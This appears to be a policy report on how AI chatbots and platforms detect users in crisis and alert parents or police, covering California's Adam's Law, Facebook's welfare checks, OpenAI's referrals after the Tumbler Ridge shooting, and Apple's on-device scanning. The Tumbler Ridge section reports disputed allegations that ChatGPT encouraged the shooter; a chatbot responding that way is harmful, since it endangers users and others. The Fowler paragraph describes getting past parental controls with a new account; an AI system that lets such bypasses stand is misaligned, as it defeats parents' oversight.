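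In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, 29% of LGBTQ+ students said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. Several students could have meant the same classmate, so the share of students outed is probably much smaller. In the same research, 44% of teachers said police had contacted at least one student at their school because of the software. That figure includes teachers at schools with a single case as well as those at schools with dozens, and it covers threats to others as well as self-harm.

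### ChatGPT's alerts to parents

OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. A parent or a teenager sends an invitation to link their accounts, and the other accepts it. If software then detects signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small trained team reviews the conversation. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI notifies the parent by email, text message or phone notification, but doesn't share the transcript. The company has also said it may contact the police if a life is in danger and it can't reach a parent.

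ChatGPT's parent alerts are much narrower than school monitoring, and the teenager has to agree to link accounts, though a 14-year-old may not feel free to refuse a parent who asks in person. The teenager can unlink the accounts later, but ChatGPT notifies the parent.

The alerts work only if they arrive in time. When Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post tested the controls in October 2025, his alert took about a day to arrive. He also got around the controls within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. One test is weak evidence of the typical delay, and OpenAI may have improved it since, but a day is far too long in an emergency. Chakarian reported missed warnings in 2026, which suggests that speed was not the only problem.

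### What Adam's Law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, Senate Bill 1119, on September 10, 2026. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes it as the only US law that requires operators of companion chatbots to assess the risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits.

The rule on alerting parents changed a great deal before the bill passed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes a 12-hour deadline for alerts in the spring version, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) shows the deadline was still there in June. The table compares the June version with the signed law as printed in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

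| | June 2026 version | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Substantial risk" of any covered harm, including financial and severe emotional harm | "Credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm |
| Duty | Notify the parent if the accounts are linked | Notify a linked parent, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line such as 988 |
| Deadline for notifying a parent | 12 hours | "As soon as practicable" |
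| Audits | Every year | Every two years, with the first due by 2029 for existing chatbots |
| Damages if a child sues | Actual and punitive | Actual, with no mention of punitive |

The most important change is the word "or", which lets an operator meet the duty by giving a child in danger a button to call 988, without alerting a parent. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) and a press release on the California Senate website both describe parent alerts as a requirement, but the law's text allows the button instead.

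If the operator chooses to alert a parent, it must tell the child, and it must not send the alert if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm. Once an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable. This second requirement has no exception for a dangerous home and isn't limited to linked accounts.

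The law also requires an operator that notifies a parent to keep any conversation showing a risk of self-harm for at least three years, and not to delete the child's account during that time. A conversation that a 15-year-old had on one terrible night could therefore still be on file when she turns 18. The text ties this duty to "notice", so an operator that only offers the helpline button seems to be exempt, which gives operators another reason to choose the button.

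Other parts of the law affect alerts less directly. Chatbots must by default forget past conversations with children, but information needed for a child's safety is exempt, so notes like OpenAI's safety summaries could continue. Children also get at most two hours of chat a day unless a parent with a linked account changes the limit. A 17-year-old who wants a third hour therefore has to link accounts with a parent, who may then receive an alert about a crisis.

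Operators must warn linked children that a parent may be notified about "potential risks to the child's safety or well-being". This wording is much broader than the trigger for an alert. A child who reads it might reasonably think that the chatbot will alert a parent if he mentions a panic attack, and so keep it to himself. An operator could avoid this by also telling him, in plain words, what it will not report.

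Most of these duties begin on July 1, 2027. They apply to operators that let children use their chatbots. The definition of a companion chatbot is broad enough that the Assembly committee counts ChatGPT and Gemini as companion chatbots. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue do not need an audit before 2032.

### Checking who is a child

To apply these rules, an operator has to know which users are under 18. Under a separate California law that takes effect in 2027, a parent who sets up a child's phone or computer can enter the child's age. The device then sends each app only the user's age group: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. Without this signal, the operator must determine users' ages under another state law, on addictive social media feeds. It can also skip age checks and treat everyone as a child, but then the two-hour limit would also apply to adults, unless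 the operator actually knew they were adults.

The signal reveals little and doesn't require anyone to upload a passport. But it can easily be wrong, since a child using a parent's old phone may count as an adult and get none of the protections. Stricter checks would identify more children but collect more data about everyone. The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would require chatbot operators to verify ages using methods such as government ID and would bar minors from AI companions, according to Tech Policy Press' *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has attacked the bill as a surveillance mandate because adults would also have to prove their age.

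Privacy groups objected less to Adam's Law. Oakland Privacy offered its support if legislators extended the protections to adults and made the audits less frequent, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted a ban on training models on children's conversations. Business groups opposed the bill most strongly, complaining about costs, vague definitions and lawsuits. The Assembly committee's summary records no objection that alerts would reveal what a teenager had said in confidence, even though parents would have received alerts about far more than suicide under the June version.

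### The PAUSE Act

A second California bill, Assembly Member Gail Pellerin's PAUSE Act (Assembly Bill 1988), would have gone further and covered adults too. It would have required operators to monitor conversations for any "credible crisis expression". GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) gives the definition as a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others, judged from context rather than from keywords alone.

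After the first such statement, the chatbot would have warned the user and referred them to 988. After a second within 72 hours, it would have stopped responding until a human moderator had read the statements in context and decided what to do. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (2026) lists the possible outcomes, including lifting the pause, closing the account and notifying "any appropriate contacts or authorities". An earlier draft had only a 20-minute pause and no moderator.

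The argument for the pause is that a break can interrupt a spiral of dark thoughts and push someone to talk to another person. Under this bill, a moderator would have had to read what Raine wrote about his suicide attempts. But the bill would also have cut off many other users just as they disclosed suicidal plans or intent for a second time. Suppose 10 million Californians use a chatbot each week, 0.15% of them express suicidal plans or intent, and a third of those do so twice within three days. Moderators would have to read messages from about 5,000 people a week, not counting false alarms, and each of those people would be unable to continue their conversation while they waited.

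Pellerin canceled three Senate committee hearings in June 2026, and the bill died in the privacy committee, according to Helms's (2026) *Legislative Update* to the state board that licenses therapists. The board had supported the bill but wanted the moderators to be trained. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon have a milder version of the idea. They require operators to do more for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Oregon leaves the form of that extra help to clinical best practice and doesn't prescribe a lockout.

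### What a teenager may keep from a parent

Parents have a strong claim to be told when their child may be suicidal. They can lock up the pills, sit with their child all night and drive to the hospital, but they often don't know anything is wrong. In a 2019 Pediatrics study of 5,137 adolescents in the Philadelphia area, half the parents of those who had thought of killing themselves did not know.

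California law also recognizes that teenagers have a claim to confidential help. From the age of 12, a minor can agree to outpatient counseling without a parent's consent if the counselor thinks they are mature enough. The counselor has to involve a parent unless the counselor decides, after talking to the minor, that this would be inappropriate. Counselors can still break confidence when a patient's life is in danger. If a girl tells her counselor that she sometimes wishes she were dead, the counselor may be able to keep that confidential, but if she says she will kill herself tonight, the counselor will probably call her mother.

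Confidentiality makes some difference to what teenagers disclose. In a randomized trial published in JAMA in 1997, Ford and colleagues had 562 California high school students listen to a recording of a doctor's visit and imagine themselves as the patient. When the doctor promised confidentiality, 46.5% were willing to talk about sensitive subjects such as mental health, compared with 39% when the doctor didn't mention it. The promise also raised the share willing to come back from 53% to 67%. The visit was imaginary and a chatbot isn't a doctor, but the results support the earlier worry that some people would tell a chatbot less if it could alert someone.

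The signed law's trigger, unlike the June version's, is close to the counselor's rule, but a different person applies it. A counselor can ask the girl what would happen if her mother knew, while an operator's reviewer must judge from the text alone whether an alert would put her in danger. If she is suicidal because her father has threatened to throw her out for being gay, she may have said so only in another chat, or not at all. Leaving the transcript out of the alert protects her only until her father asks what is wrong.

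Operators could reduce this risk by letting a teenager name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counselor, when the accounts are linked. If the teenager said home was unsafe, the alert would go to the second adult. The law does not require this and does not seem to accept it as a substitute for telling the parent, but an operator could combine it with the 988 button.

### Does liability lower the threshold?

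A child who suffers actual harm because an operator broke the crisis rules can sue for damages. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 per child for an intentional one. The law doesn't replace other claims, such as wrongful death.

Suppose a company expects each missed case to cost it $2 million in court and each false alert to cost it $20 in staff time and complaints. If it considered only its own money, it would alert parents even if just one flag in 100,000 were real. The other 99,999 families would bear most of the harm from the false alerts. No company would go that far, since parents would soon ignore the alerts, but companies still have a financial incentive to send more of them.

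Adam's Law weakens this pressure in two ways. The helpline button lets an operator respond to a doubtful flag without telling anyone, so the operator can set a low threshold for showing the button and a high one for alerting parents. The law also forbids alerts that risk serious harm, so a teenager harmed by a reckless alert might be able to sue as well, although she would have to prove what the operator should have known about her home.

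The duty also begins only when the operator "determines" that a threat is credible and imminent. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to determine this as rarely as possible, but that would be risky because, according to Tech Policy Press, the existing lawsuits mainly allege that companies recognized a crisis and did nothing. Referrals to crisis lines did not protect OpenAI from the Raines' lawsuit, so some operators will probably both show the button and alert the parent.

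The audits could show which approach operators take. But the law doesn't require audit reports to include how many alerts an operator sent, how many were mistaken, or what happened to the children afterwards.

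## Alerting the police: Facebook's welfare checks and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

The police can respond at night, when a parent may be asleep or a friend may be too far away. They can break down a door and take someone to a hospital against their will, but they sometimes hurt the person they came to help. In 2017, Facebook began asking police to check on users its software had flagged as suicidal. OpenAI has said that it calls the police about threats to other people but not about adults who threaten only themselves. A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 put OpenAI under pressure to call the police more often.

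### How Facebook's system worked

Facebook users could report worrying posts long before 2017, when the company made it a priority to have software look for them too. YR Media's *4 Reasons You Should Care About Facebook’s Suicide Prevention Tool* traces the decision to several suicides broadcast on Facebook Live, including that of a 12-year-old girl.

The software scanned both the post and its comments. SOVA's *How Facebook Tries to Prevent Suicide* gives "Are you OK?" and "Can I help?" as examples of comments that could point to suicidal thoughts. Facebook also used comments to rank cases, since "Tell me where you are" suggests more urgency than "I'm here for you". Posts that scored above a threshold went to human reviewers, the most urgent first. Reviewers could send the person a list of helplines or, if the danger seemed immediate, have Facebook phone the local emergency services.

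Friends' comments are useful because friends know the writer. If a student posts that her dissertation is killing her, her friends will probably reply with jokes, but if they start asking where she is, something is wrong. A chatbot operator doesn't have comments like these to check, because nobody else has seen the conversation.

In MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, said the system had led to about 100 calls to emergency responders in its first month and 3,500 reports in its first year, nearly ten a day. Davis took the increase as a sign that the technology was working well. But a lower threshold for contacting responders would have produced the same increase, even if many of the reports were mistaken.

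Natasha Singer of The New York Times found one doubtful case in police records in 2018. Facebook had alerted police in Ohio to a woman who had posted that she was going to kill herself when she got home. She told the officer that she wasn't suicidal. He told her she had to go to a hospital, voluntarily or in custody, and drove her there. The records don't show whether she was denying a real danger, as some of the people Koko flagged seem to have done, or Facebook was wrong.

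*Ethics and artificial intelligence* (Pawson, Muriello and colleagues, 2018), a paper by Facebook staff, describes their ethical choices and the competing values at stake in the design. Outside researchers also wanted data. They would have needed to know what the officers found to work out how many calls were false alarms, and they would have needed a sample of the posts the software passed over to estimate how many people it missed. Ian Barnett and John Torous argued in Annals of Internal Medicine in 2019 that Facebook was doing public health work without the openness that medicine expects. The law professor Mason Marks warned the same year that the company's calls could lead to needless police violence and hospital stays.

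Facebook left the European Union out of the launch. EU data protection law gives special protection to health information, which probably includes a suicide risk score. In 2020 the company introduced a limited version in Europe that could hide or remove posts about suicide and self-harm but did not send them to reviewers who could call emergency services.

Meta, as the company is now called, still uses software to look for such posts. It says in a note added to Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018) that its algorithms are meant to identify content about suicide and self-injury, not to diagnose anyone. That is a sensible limit on what a classifier can know, but it is hard to reconcile with calling the police, who will ask about the person rather than the post.

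### What happens when the police arrive

Nobody seems to have published a study of what happened to the people Facebook asked police to visit, so the evidence must come from police work in general. Some visits save lives. In Neosho, Missouri, an officer woke a mother and got her daughter to a hospital after an overdose, which a helpline banner could not have done.

Other visits end in injury or death. The Washington Post counted 178 people whom US police shot dead between 2019 and 2021 after someone called for help for them. That is a tiny share of all such calls. Injuries are more common. Laniyonu and Goff (2021) estimated, from the records of several US police departments, that police injured people with serious mental illness at almost 11 times the rate for everyone else. Their figure includes arrests and street stops, so the rate for welfare checks alone could be quite different. It would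 presumably be lower in countries where most officers don't carry guns.

A visit can also lead to an involuntary hospital stay. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) studied people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whom doctors had evaluated for one. Some doctors admitted many more patients than others, so the researchers could compare similar people who happened to see different doctors. Among patients whom some doctors would have admitted and others wouldn't, being admitted nearly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months. This doesn't apply to patients whom almost any doctor would admit. But an operator that calls the police after reading a few paragraphs of text will probably send them to many borderline cases.

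Even good judgment about who is at risk would lead to many police visits. If police had visited every veteran rated at high acute risk in the study by Saulnier and colleagues, they would have visited about 800 people for each one who died within the month. Some of the other 799 would have welcomed the help, but some would never again have told anyone how they felt.

Crisis lines face the same decision every day and seldom call emergency services. Fewer than 2% of calls to the 988 line involve them, according to 988. The share is much higher when a counselor thinks the caller is in immediate danger. Gould and colleagues (2016) examined 491 such calls to the line that became 988. Counselors got the caller to help with a plan to stay safe in 76% of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in 25%. Trans Lifeline, a helpline for transgender people, never sends emergency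 services without the caller's consent.

A counselor can ask a caller whether he is alone and whether he would put his pills in another room while they talk, and she can call an ambulance if he stops answering. A reviewer at a chatbot company reads what someone typed some time ago and has to guess how that person is now. The reviewer may also have only an email address and a rough location for the person, not a home address.

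### Where OpenAI draws the line

In August 2025, OpenAI said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, citing the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". Three weeks later, its chief executive announced an exception for suicidal teenagers whose parents OpenAI can't reach (Altman, 2025, *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*). Fox News' *ChatGPT may alert police suicidal teens* quotes Altman calling this "very reasonable".

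OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, gives the fullest account of the current rules. Software flags an account, and trained staff read the conversation along with what came before it. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. If the investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

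| | Threat to others | Suicidal adult | Suicidal teenager |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | May tell the police if the threat is imminent | Does not tell the police | No separate rule |
| September 2025 | May send plans to harm others to human review | No change announced | Tries the parents, then the authorities if harm is imminent |
| April 2026 | Tells the police if the risk is imminent and credible | Offers crisis resources and, in the most serious cases, urges the user to seek emergency help | May notify a linked parent |

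For adults, the 2025 policy still seems to hold. In April OpenAI described crisis resources for people at risk of suicide and an alert to a contact they had chosen, and it mentioned the police only in connection with harm to others. But it did not repeat its 2025 statement that it doesn't refer self-harm cases to the police. That statement also included the word "currently", so it never promised adults who confide in ChatGPT that the practice would continue.

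### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described scenes of gun violence. Employees discussed whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. She later opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. On February 10, 2026, in Tumbler Ridge, she killed eight people, injured dozens more and then killed herself.

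Much of this comes from OpenAI. Two weeks after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral then required. OpenAI had begun changing its criteria some months before the letter. Reviewers no longer need to see a target, a method and a time before calling the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account if the company found it today.

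On September 21, 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco, giving a different account of the decision. They allege that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (Weichel, 2026). No court has tested these allegations. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the suit is the 38th over the shooting in that court and that the province expects to amend its complaint once it has the chat logs.

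OpenAI and the plaintiffs also disagree about what ChatGPT told her. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes it as writing, "You can still be twisted," and advising her to be clever about it. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. In a motion to dismiss that became public in December, the company said ChatGPT had refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026).

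If the second number is right, ChatGPT responded hundreds of times as though she needed help. The June 2025 review instead assessed whether she had broken the rules and whether she was dangerous enough to report to the police. It led to a ban, which closed her account but did not put her in touch with anyone.

The province's lawyers write that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." It could have, but the RCMP said after the shooting that officers had already been to the family's home several times over the shooter's mental health. They had once seized guns there and later returned them. A call from OpenAI eight months before the attack might have led officers to take the guns again, or they might only have added it to their existing records on her.

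The Canadian government wanted new criteria and a review of old flags. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that the minister asked Altman to re-examine every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP. The trouble with keeping flags is that people whose conversations a reviewer had read and dismissed could now be visited by the police under rules that did not exist when they wrote.

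OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't say how many led to an arrest, how many concerned a specific victim or how the total compared with earlier quarters. One of the two news reports OpenAI offered as evidence of success concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody, then went home with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission is serious, because the replies can show whether a user was planning something or playing along with a story. As with Facebook's 3,500 reports, nobody outside the company can tell how often the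 referrals were right.

It is also unclear whether the reviewers can keep up. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group with millions of messages to get through.

### Does a chatbot operator have a therapist's duty to warn?

British Columbia's first claim rests on a California case about a therapist. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she came back from Brazil. He didn't name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly, decided he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and two months later Poddar killed her.

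Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, such as by warning the victim or telling the police. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," the court wrote. The state later narrowed the liability by statute to cases where a patient tells the therapist of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

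OpenAI argues, with some justification, that it isn't a therapist and has no such duty. A therapist examines patients, knows their history and sees perhaps 30 people a week, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users whom no one at the company has met. The public record also doesn't make clear whether Van Rootselaar threatened anyone a reviewer could have identified. Liability would also push operators to report too many people, as it does with alerts to parents, and a novelist writing about a murder could be reported to the police rather than just shown a banner. After the shooting, Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada asked how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state", in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

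The case for a duty doesn't depend on ChatGPT being a therapist, though. The court in *Tarasoff* cared about the therapist's relationship with the patient because it let him learn of the danger and act on it. OpenAI's reviewers had read the conversations, and a phone call would have taken the company almost no effort. OpenAI had also told the public that it looked for such threats and might refer them. The province bases another of its claims on this, arguing that OpenAI took on the job and then did it carelessly.

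That last argument could backfire. If a company becomes liable because it looked for danger and said so, its easiest defense is to look less or say less. A duty based on what the operator should have known would instead encourage companies to scan everything, and neither outcome would be good for users.

The duty hasn't clearly worked for therapists either. Griffin Edwards (2014) compared US states before and after they adopted it and found that a mandatory duty to warn was associated with a 5% rise in homicides. He suggested that patients may hide violent thoughts, or that therapists may avoid patients who have them. States differ in many other ways, so this is far from proof that the duty caused the rise.

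It still seems reasonable to require an operator to alert the police once a trained reviewer has concluded that a user is about to attack someone. This narrow duty wouldn't require the operator to search for such users, and it wouldn't cover vague or fictional violence. Whether it would make OpenAI liable for Tumbler Ridge depends on what its reviewers concluded, which is disputed. OpenAI says it found no imminent plan, and the province says the people who read the messages wanted to call the police.

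### Could the same channel be used for suicide?

California's courts have been reluctant to extend *Tarasoff* to people who endanger only themselves. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the parents of a young woman who had killed herself argued that her psychiatrist should have warned them. The Court of Appeal held that he had no such duty, because the risk was to the patient herself and confidentiality mattered more. A court that follows *Bellah* would have little reason to make OpenAI report suicidal adults.

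The Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, lets companies that carry or store people's messages disclose them to the authorities in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury to "any person", including the person who wrote them. It is uncertain whether the act covers chatbots. According to Bot Mutiny, the judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases found that OpenAI had not shown that it applies to ChatGPT. If the act doesn't apply, it won't stop OpenAI from calling the police about a suicidal user either.

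The practical obstacles to calling the police are small. OpenAI already has the detectors, the reviewers and a contact at the RCMP, and it has said it would alert the authorities about suicidal teenagers. The lawsuits from bereaved families also give it a financial reason to call.

The best reason to think OpenAI will limit its referrals to the police is how many there could be. An estimated 1.35 million people write to ChatGPT about suicidal plans or intent each week. If OpenAI referred just 1% of them, it would make 13,500 referrals a week, compared with about 15 now. Its reviewers could not handle that many, and neither could many police forces.

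So policy is more likely to change gradually, through cases that are hard to classify, than suddenly. Danger to oneself and danger to others often go together. Van Rootselaar killed herself, and Peterson and colleagues (2021) found that nearly half of 170 mass shooters in the United States had told someone of their plans beforehand, and that suicidal shooters were more likely to have done so. A reviewer who has learned this will look harder at an angry man who says he wants to die. Under criteria that no longer require a target, a method or a time, "I want it all to end, and they'll be sorry" could be enough for a referral, even though most people who write something like that are no danger to anyone else.

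OpenAI could guard against this by requiring evidence of a threat to another person before referring any adult to the police, and by recording the reason for each referral. It could then publish how many referrals involved a user who had also talked about suicide, and how many of those users turned out to threaten only themselves. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI has promised its first Community Safety Report for early 2027. The company has not said whether the report will include referral figures.

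## Detecting distress on the user's own device: Apple's two systems

A referral to the police starts with a conversation on a company's servers, but a modern phone can run a classifier itself, so nobody else has to receive the text or learn the result. In August 2021 Apple announced two systems that would analyze images, rather than text, on the phone. One warns children about nude photos. The other, which Apple later dropped, would have reported users to Apple for storing images of child sexual abuse.

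### A warning that stays on the phone

The first system, Communication Safety, checks photos and videos that a child receives or tries to send. According to Apple's help page, a classifier on the device looks for nudity and, since iOS 27, gore or violence. If it detects any, the device blurs the image, warns the child and offers options such as messaging a trusted adult or blocking the sender. A child who still wants to look gets another warning. If the parents have set a passcode, a child under 13 also needs a parent to enter it. Apple doesn't receive the image or any indication that the device detected something.

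In a security review of both systems, Apple (2021) argued that false positives do much less harm when the phone sends nothing automatically or silently. A teenager who taps through a mistaken warning just sees a harmless picture.

In the original design, if parents had opted in and a child under 13 went ahead after two warnings, the phone would have notified the parents, even when the classifier was wrong. They could then have checked the picture on the child's phone. Critics feared that these notices could out gay children, and Apple removed them before launching the feature that December. The passcode still involves a parent, but the child has to ask for it and can back out without anyone knowing. Information reaches Apple only if the child presses a button to report someone who sent a nude image. Apple then reviews the image and may pass it to the police.

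### A match that goes to Apple

The abandoned system would have looked for known abuse images among photos being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage. It would have relied on hashes, which are short numbers computed from images. An image's hash stays the same if someone crops or resizes the image.

1. Child safety organizations under at least two different governments give Apple hashes of known abuse images. Apple puts only the hashes that both supplied into the phone's operating system, in encrypted form.
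2. Before uploading a photo, the phone compares its hash with the list. The encryption hides the result even from the phone.
3. The phone attaches an encrypted "safety voucher" to the photo, containing the result and a low-resolution copy.
4. Apple's servers cannot open any vouchers until an account has about 30 matches. They can then open only the matching ones.
5. An Apple employee looks at the copies. If they show abuse, Apple closes the account and reports it to a US clearinghouse that works with the police.

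Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) explains how the fourth step is possible. Software can split a secret key into 1,000 pieces so that any ten can rebuild the key but nine reveal nothing about it. In Apple's system, each matching photo would have supplied one piece.

The system was also very accurate in Apple's test, with three false matches in 100 million ordinary photos. To be safe, Apple assumed a higher rate of one in a million. At that rate, about one in ten libraries of 100,000 photos would contain a false match, and 30 false matches in one library would be almost impossible.

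This protection would not work for a distress detector. Apple was comparing photos with a fixed list, but there is no list of every way to say that you want to die, so a classifier has to classify sentences it has never seen. At the 1% false alarm rate of Verily's filter, 3,000 harmless messages would produce 30 false flags. By the end, Adam Raine was sending ChatGPT that many messages every ten days. Waiting for 30 matches would also delay help that a person in crisis needs immediately.

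Apple paused the plan within weeks and gave it up in December 2022. When Sarah Gardner of the Heat Initiative, a child safety campaign, asked the company to revive it, Apple (2023) replied that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". It also feared demands to search people's messages, including text.

### Why scanning on a phone can still be surveillance

Fourteen computer security researchers had made that case two years earlier in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). The paper examines client-side scanning, in which software on a person's own device searches for targeted content and alerts someone else. It describes this as "bulk intercept, albeit automated and distributed". Encrypting a message does not keep it private if software has already read it and can report what it found. Antivirus software also scans a device, but it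 protects the owner, whereas a client-side scanner can be used against them.

Their other main argument is that only policy limits such a system. A government could order Apple to add pictures of protesters to the list. Apple could lower the threshold from 30 matches to one, or extend the scan from photos to text in a software update. The researchers expected text scanning to be especially error-prone. A scanner that counted suspicious words, as Europol's tools do, would flag hunters, gun collectors and writers.

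Abelson and colleagues say their analysis holds no matter whom the software notifies, even if it only warns the user. This seems to overstate the loss of privacy, since a child who dismisses a warning has revealed nothing to anyone. But their concern about risk is reasonable, because once every phone can recognize something, a company can start reporting it with just an update.

The history of Communication Safety supports both views. In 2021 it was off by default and checked images in one app. It now covers video, FaceTime, AirDrop and some apps from other companies, and it is on by default for children under 18. Apple still receives no report unless the child chooses to send one. But *Apple faces new UK rules over nude images on children’s iPhones* (Mendes, 2026) describes a planned British law that would require Apple and Google to prevent children from seeing, making or sending nude pictures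 on their devices. That would turn a warning many teenagers can now override into a block.

It therefore helps to ask separately where software reads the material and where the result goes.

| | Only the user learns the result | Someone else learns the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Software runs on the phone** | Communication Safety | Apple's abandoned photo scanning |
| **Software runs on a company's servers** | Claude's crisis banner, if Anthropic keeps no flags | ChatGPT's alerts to parents |

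For someone who fears the police or a parent, it matters far more who receives the result than where the software runs. A phone that scanned every chat and sent the names of suicidal users to a company would be part of a monitoring apparatus, even if the text never left the phone.

A result can also spread without anyone meaning to build such a system. Waichulis (2026), in *iOS 27 now lets apps ask your iPhone if you're being scammed*, describes a feature that gives apps a phone's assessment of whether its owner is being scammed. The same arrangement for suicide risk would let a shopping app or an insurer's app check whether the owner was in crisis, so a distress detector should give its result only to the person it concerns.

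### Can a phone recognize suicidal thoughts?

Phones can now run language models with a few billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. *Menta* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model to detect stress, depression and suicide risk in Reddit posts. The model takes up 2.33 gigabytes of storage and used about three gigabytes of memory on an iPhone 15 Pro Max. It matched two older models roughly two to three times its size at detecting stress and depression, but did much worse than they did at detecting suicide risk.

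*Beyond Scale* (Jia, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared small models with GPT-4 on the same sets of posts, without training them for the task, and scored them by F1, where 1 is perfect. The best small model was Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini, which is about the size of Menta.

| Task | Menta, accuracy | Two larger models, accuracy | Phi-3.5-Mini, F1 | GPT-4, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell suicidal posts from depressed ones | 60% | 68% and 72% | 0.74 | 0.80 |
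| Detect any sign of suicide risk | 51% | 73% and 87% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Sort users into five levels of risk | 35% | 40% and 48% | 0.34 | 0.41 |

Menta's 51% accuracy is lower than a useless program would have scored by flagging everyone, because experts had labeled about 78% of the users in that dataset as at risk. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) warns that overall accuracy can look respectable for a model that flags nearly every caller or none. Sensitivity and specificity would be more informative.

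It is also odd that Phi-3.5-Mini, with no special training, seems to beat Menta at recognizing suicidal posts. Several researchers worked on both studies, but the studies used different measures. The difference in measures probably explains little of the gap, because suicidal posts made up about half the test. The most likely explanation is that small changes in prompts and setup make a large difference, which is a reason to distrust any single figure.

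The subtitle of *Beyond Scale* calls small models "comparable to GPT-4", but GPT-4 did better in every comparison in the table. The version of GPT-4 tested dates from 2023. Today's large models are much more capable, so the gap may now be wider, though small models have improved too.

Detecting distress on a phone may not require a model as big as Menta. *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026) found that DistilBERT, which has only about 66 million parameters, came close to a larger model at detecting suicidal ideation in posts. The most sensitive model in that study caught 87% of cases but raised more false alarms. The best model overall depended on how the researchers split the data for testing.

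Compressing a model to fit on a phone seems to do little damage. *MedPsy* (2026) shrank two medical models by more than two-thirds, and their scores on a set of tests fell by less than one point. With stronger compression, the 1.7-billion-parameter model deteriorated about twice as fast as the four-billion-parameter one.

Length may be a bigger problem. Menta's app cuts off posts after 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words. Sophie Rottenberg's log ran to nearly 1,800 pages. A phone that read only the last few messages could catch a plain statement of intent but would miss a slow change over several months.

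These models are too unreliable to justify alerting a user's family. They could justify showing a helpline panel that the user can close, though some people who need it would never see it.

### Training across phones without collecting the text

A company that never receives its users' messages has little data to learn from. Federated learning partly solves this problem, and Google has used it to improve word suggestions on its phone keyboard.

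Each phone downloads the current model, trains it briefly on text stored on the phone, and sends back the changes to the model's parameters, but not the text. A server averages the changes from many phones, giving more weight to phones with more examples, and sends out the improved model for another round. In a distress detector, the examples might come from users who tapped "I'm fine" or "This was right" when a helpline panel appeared.

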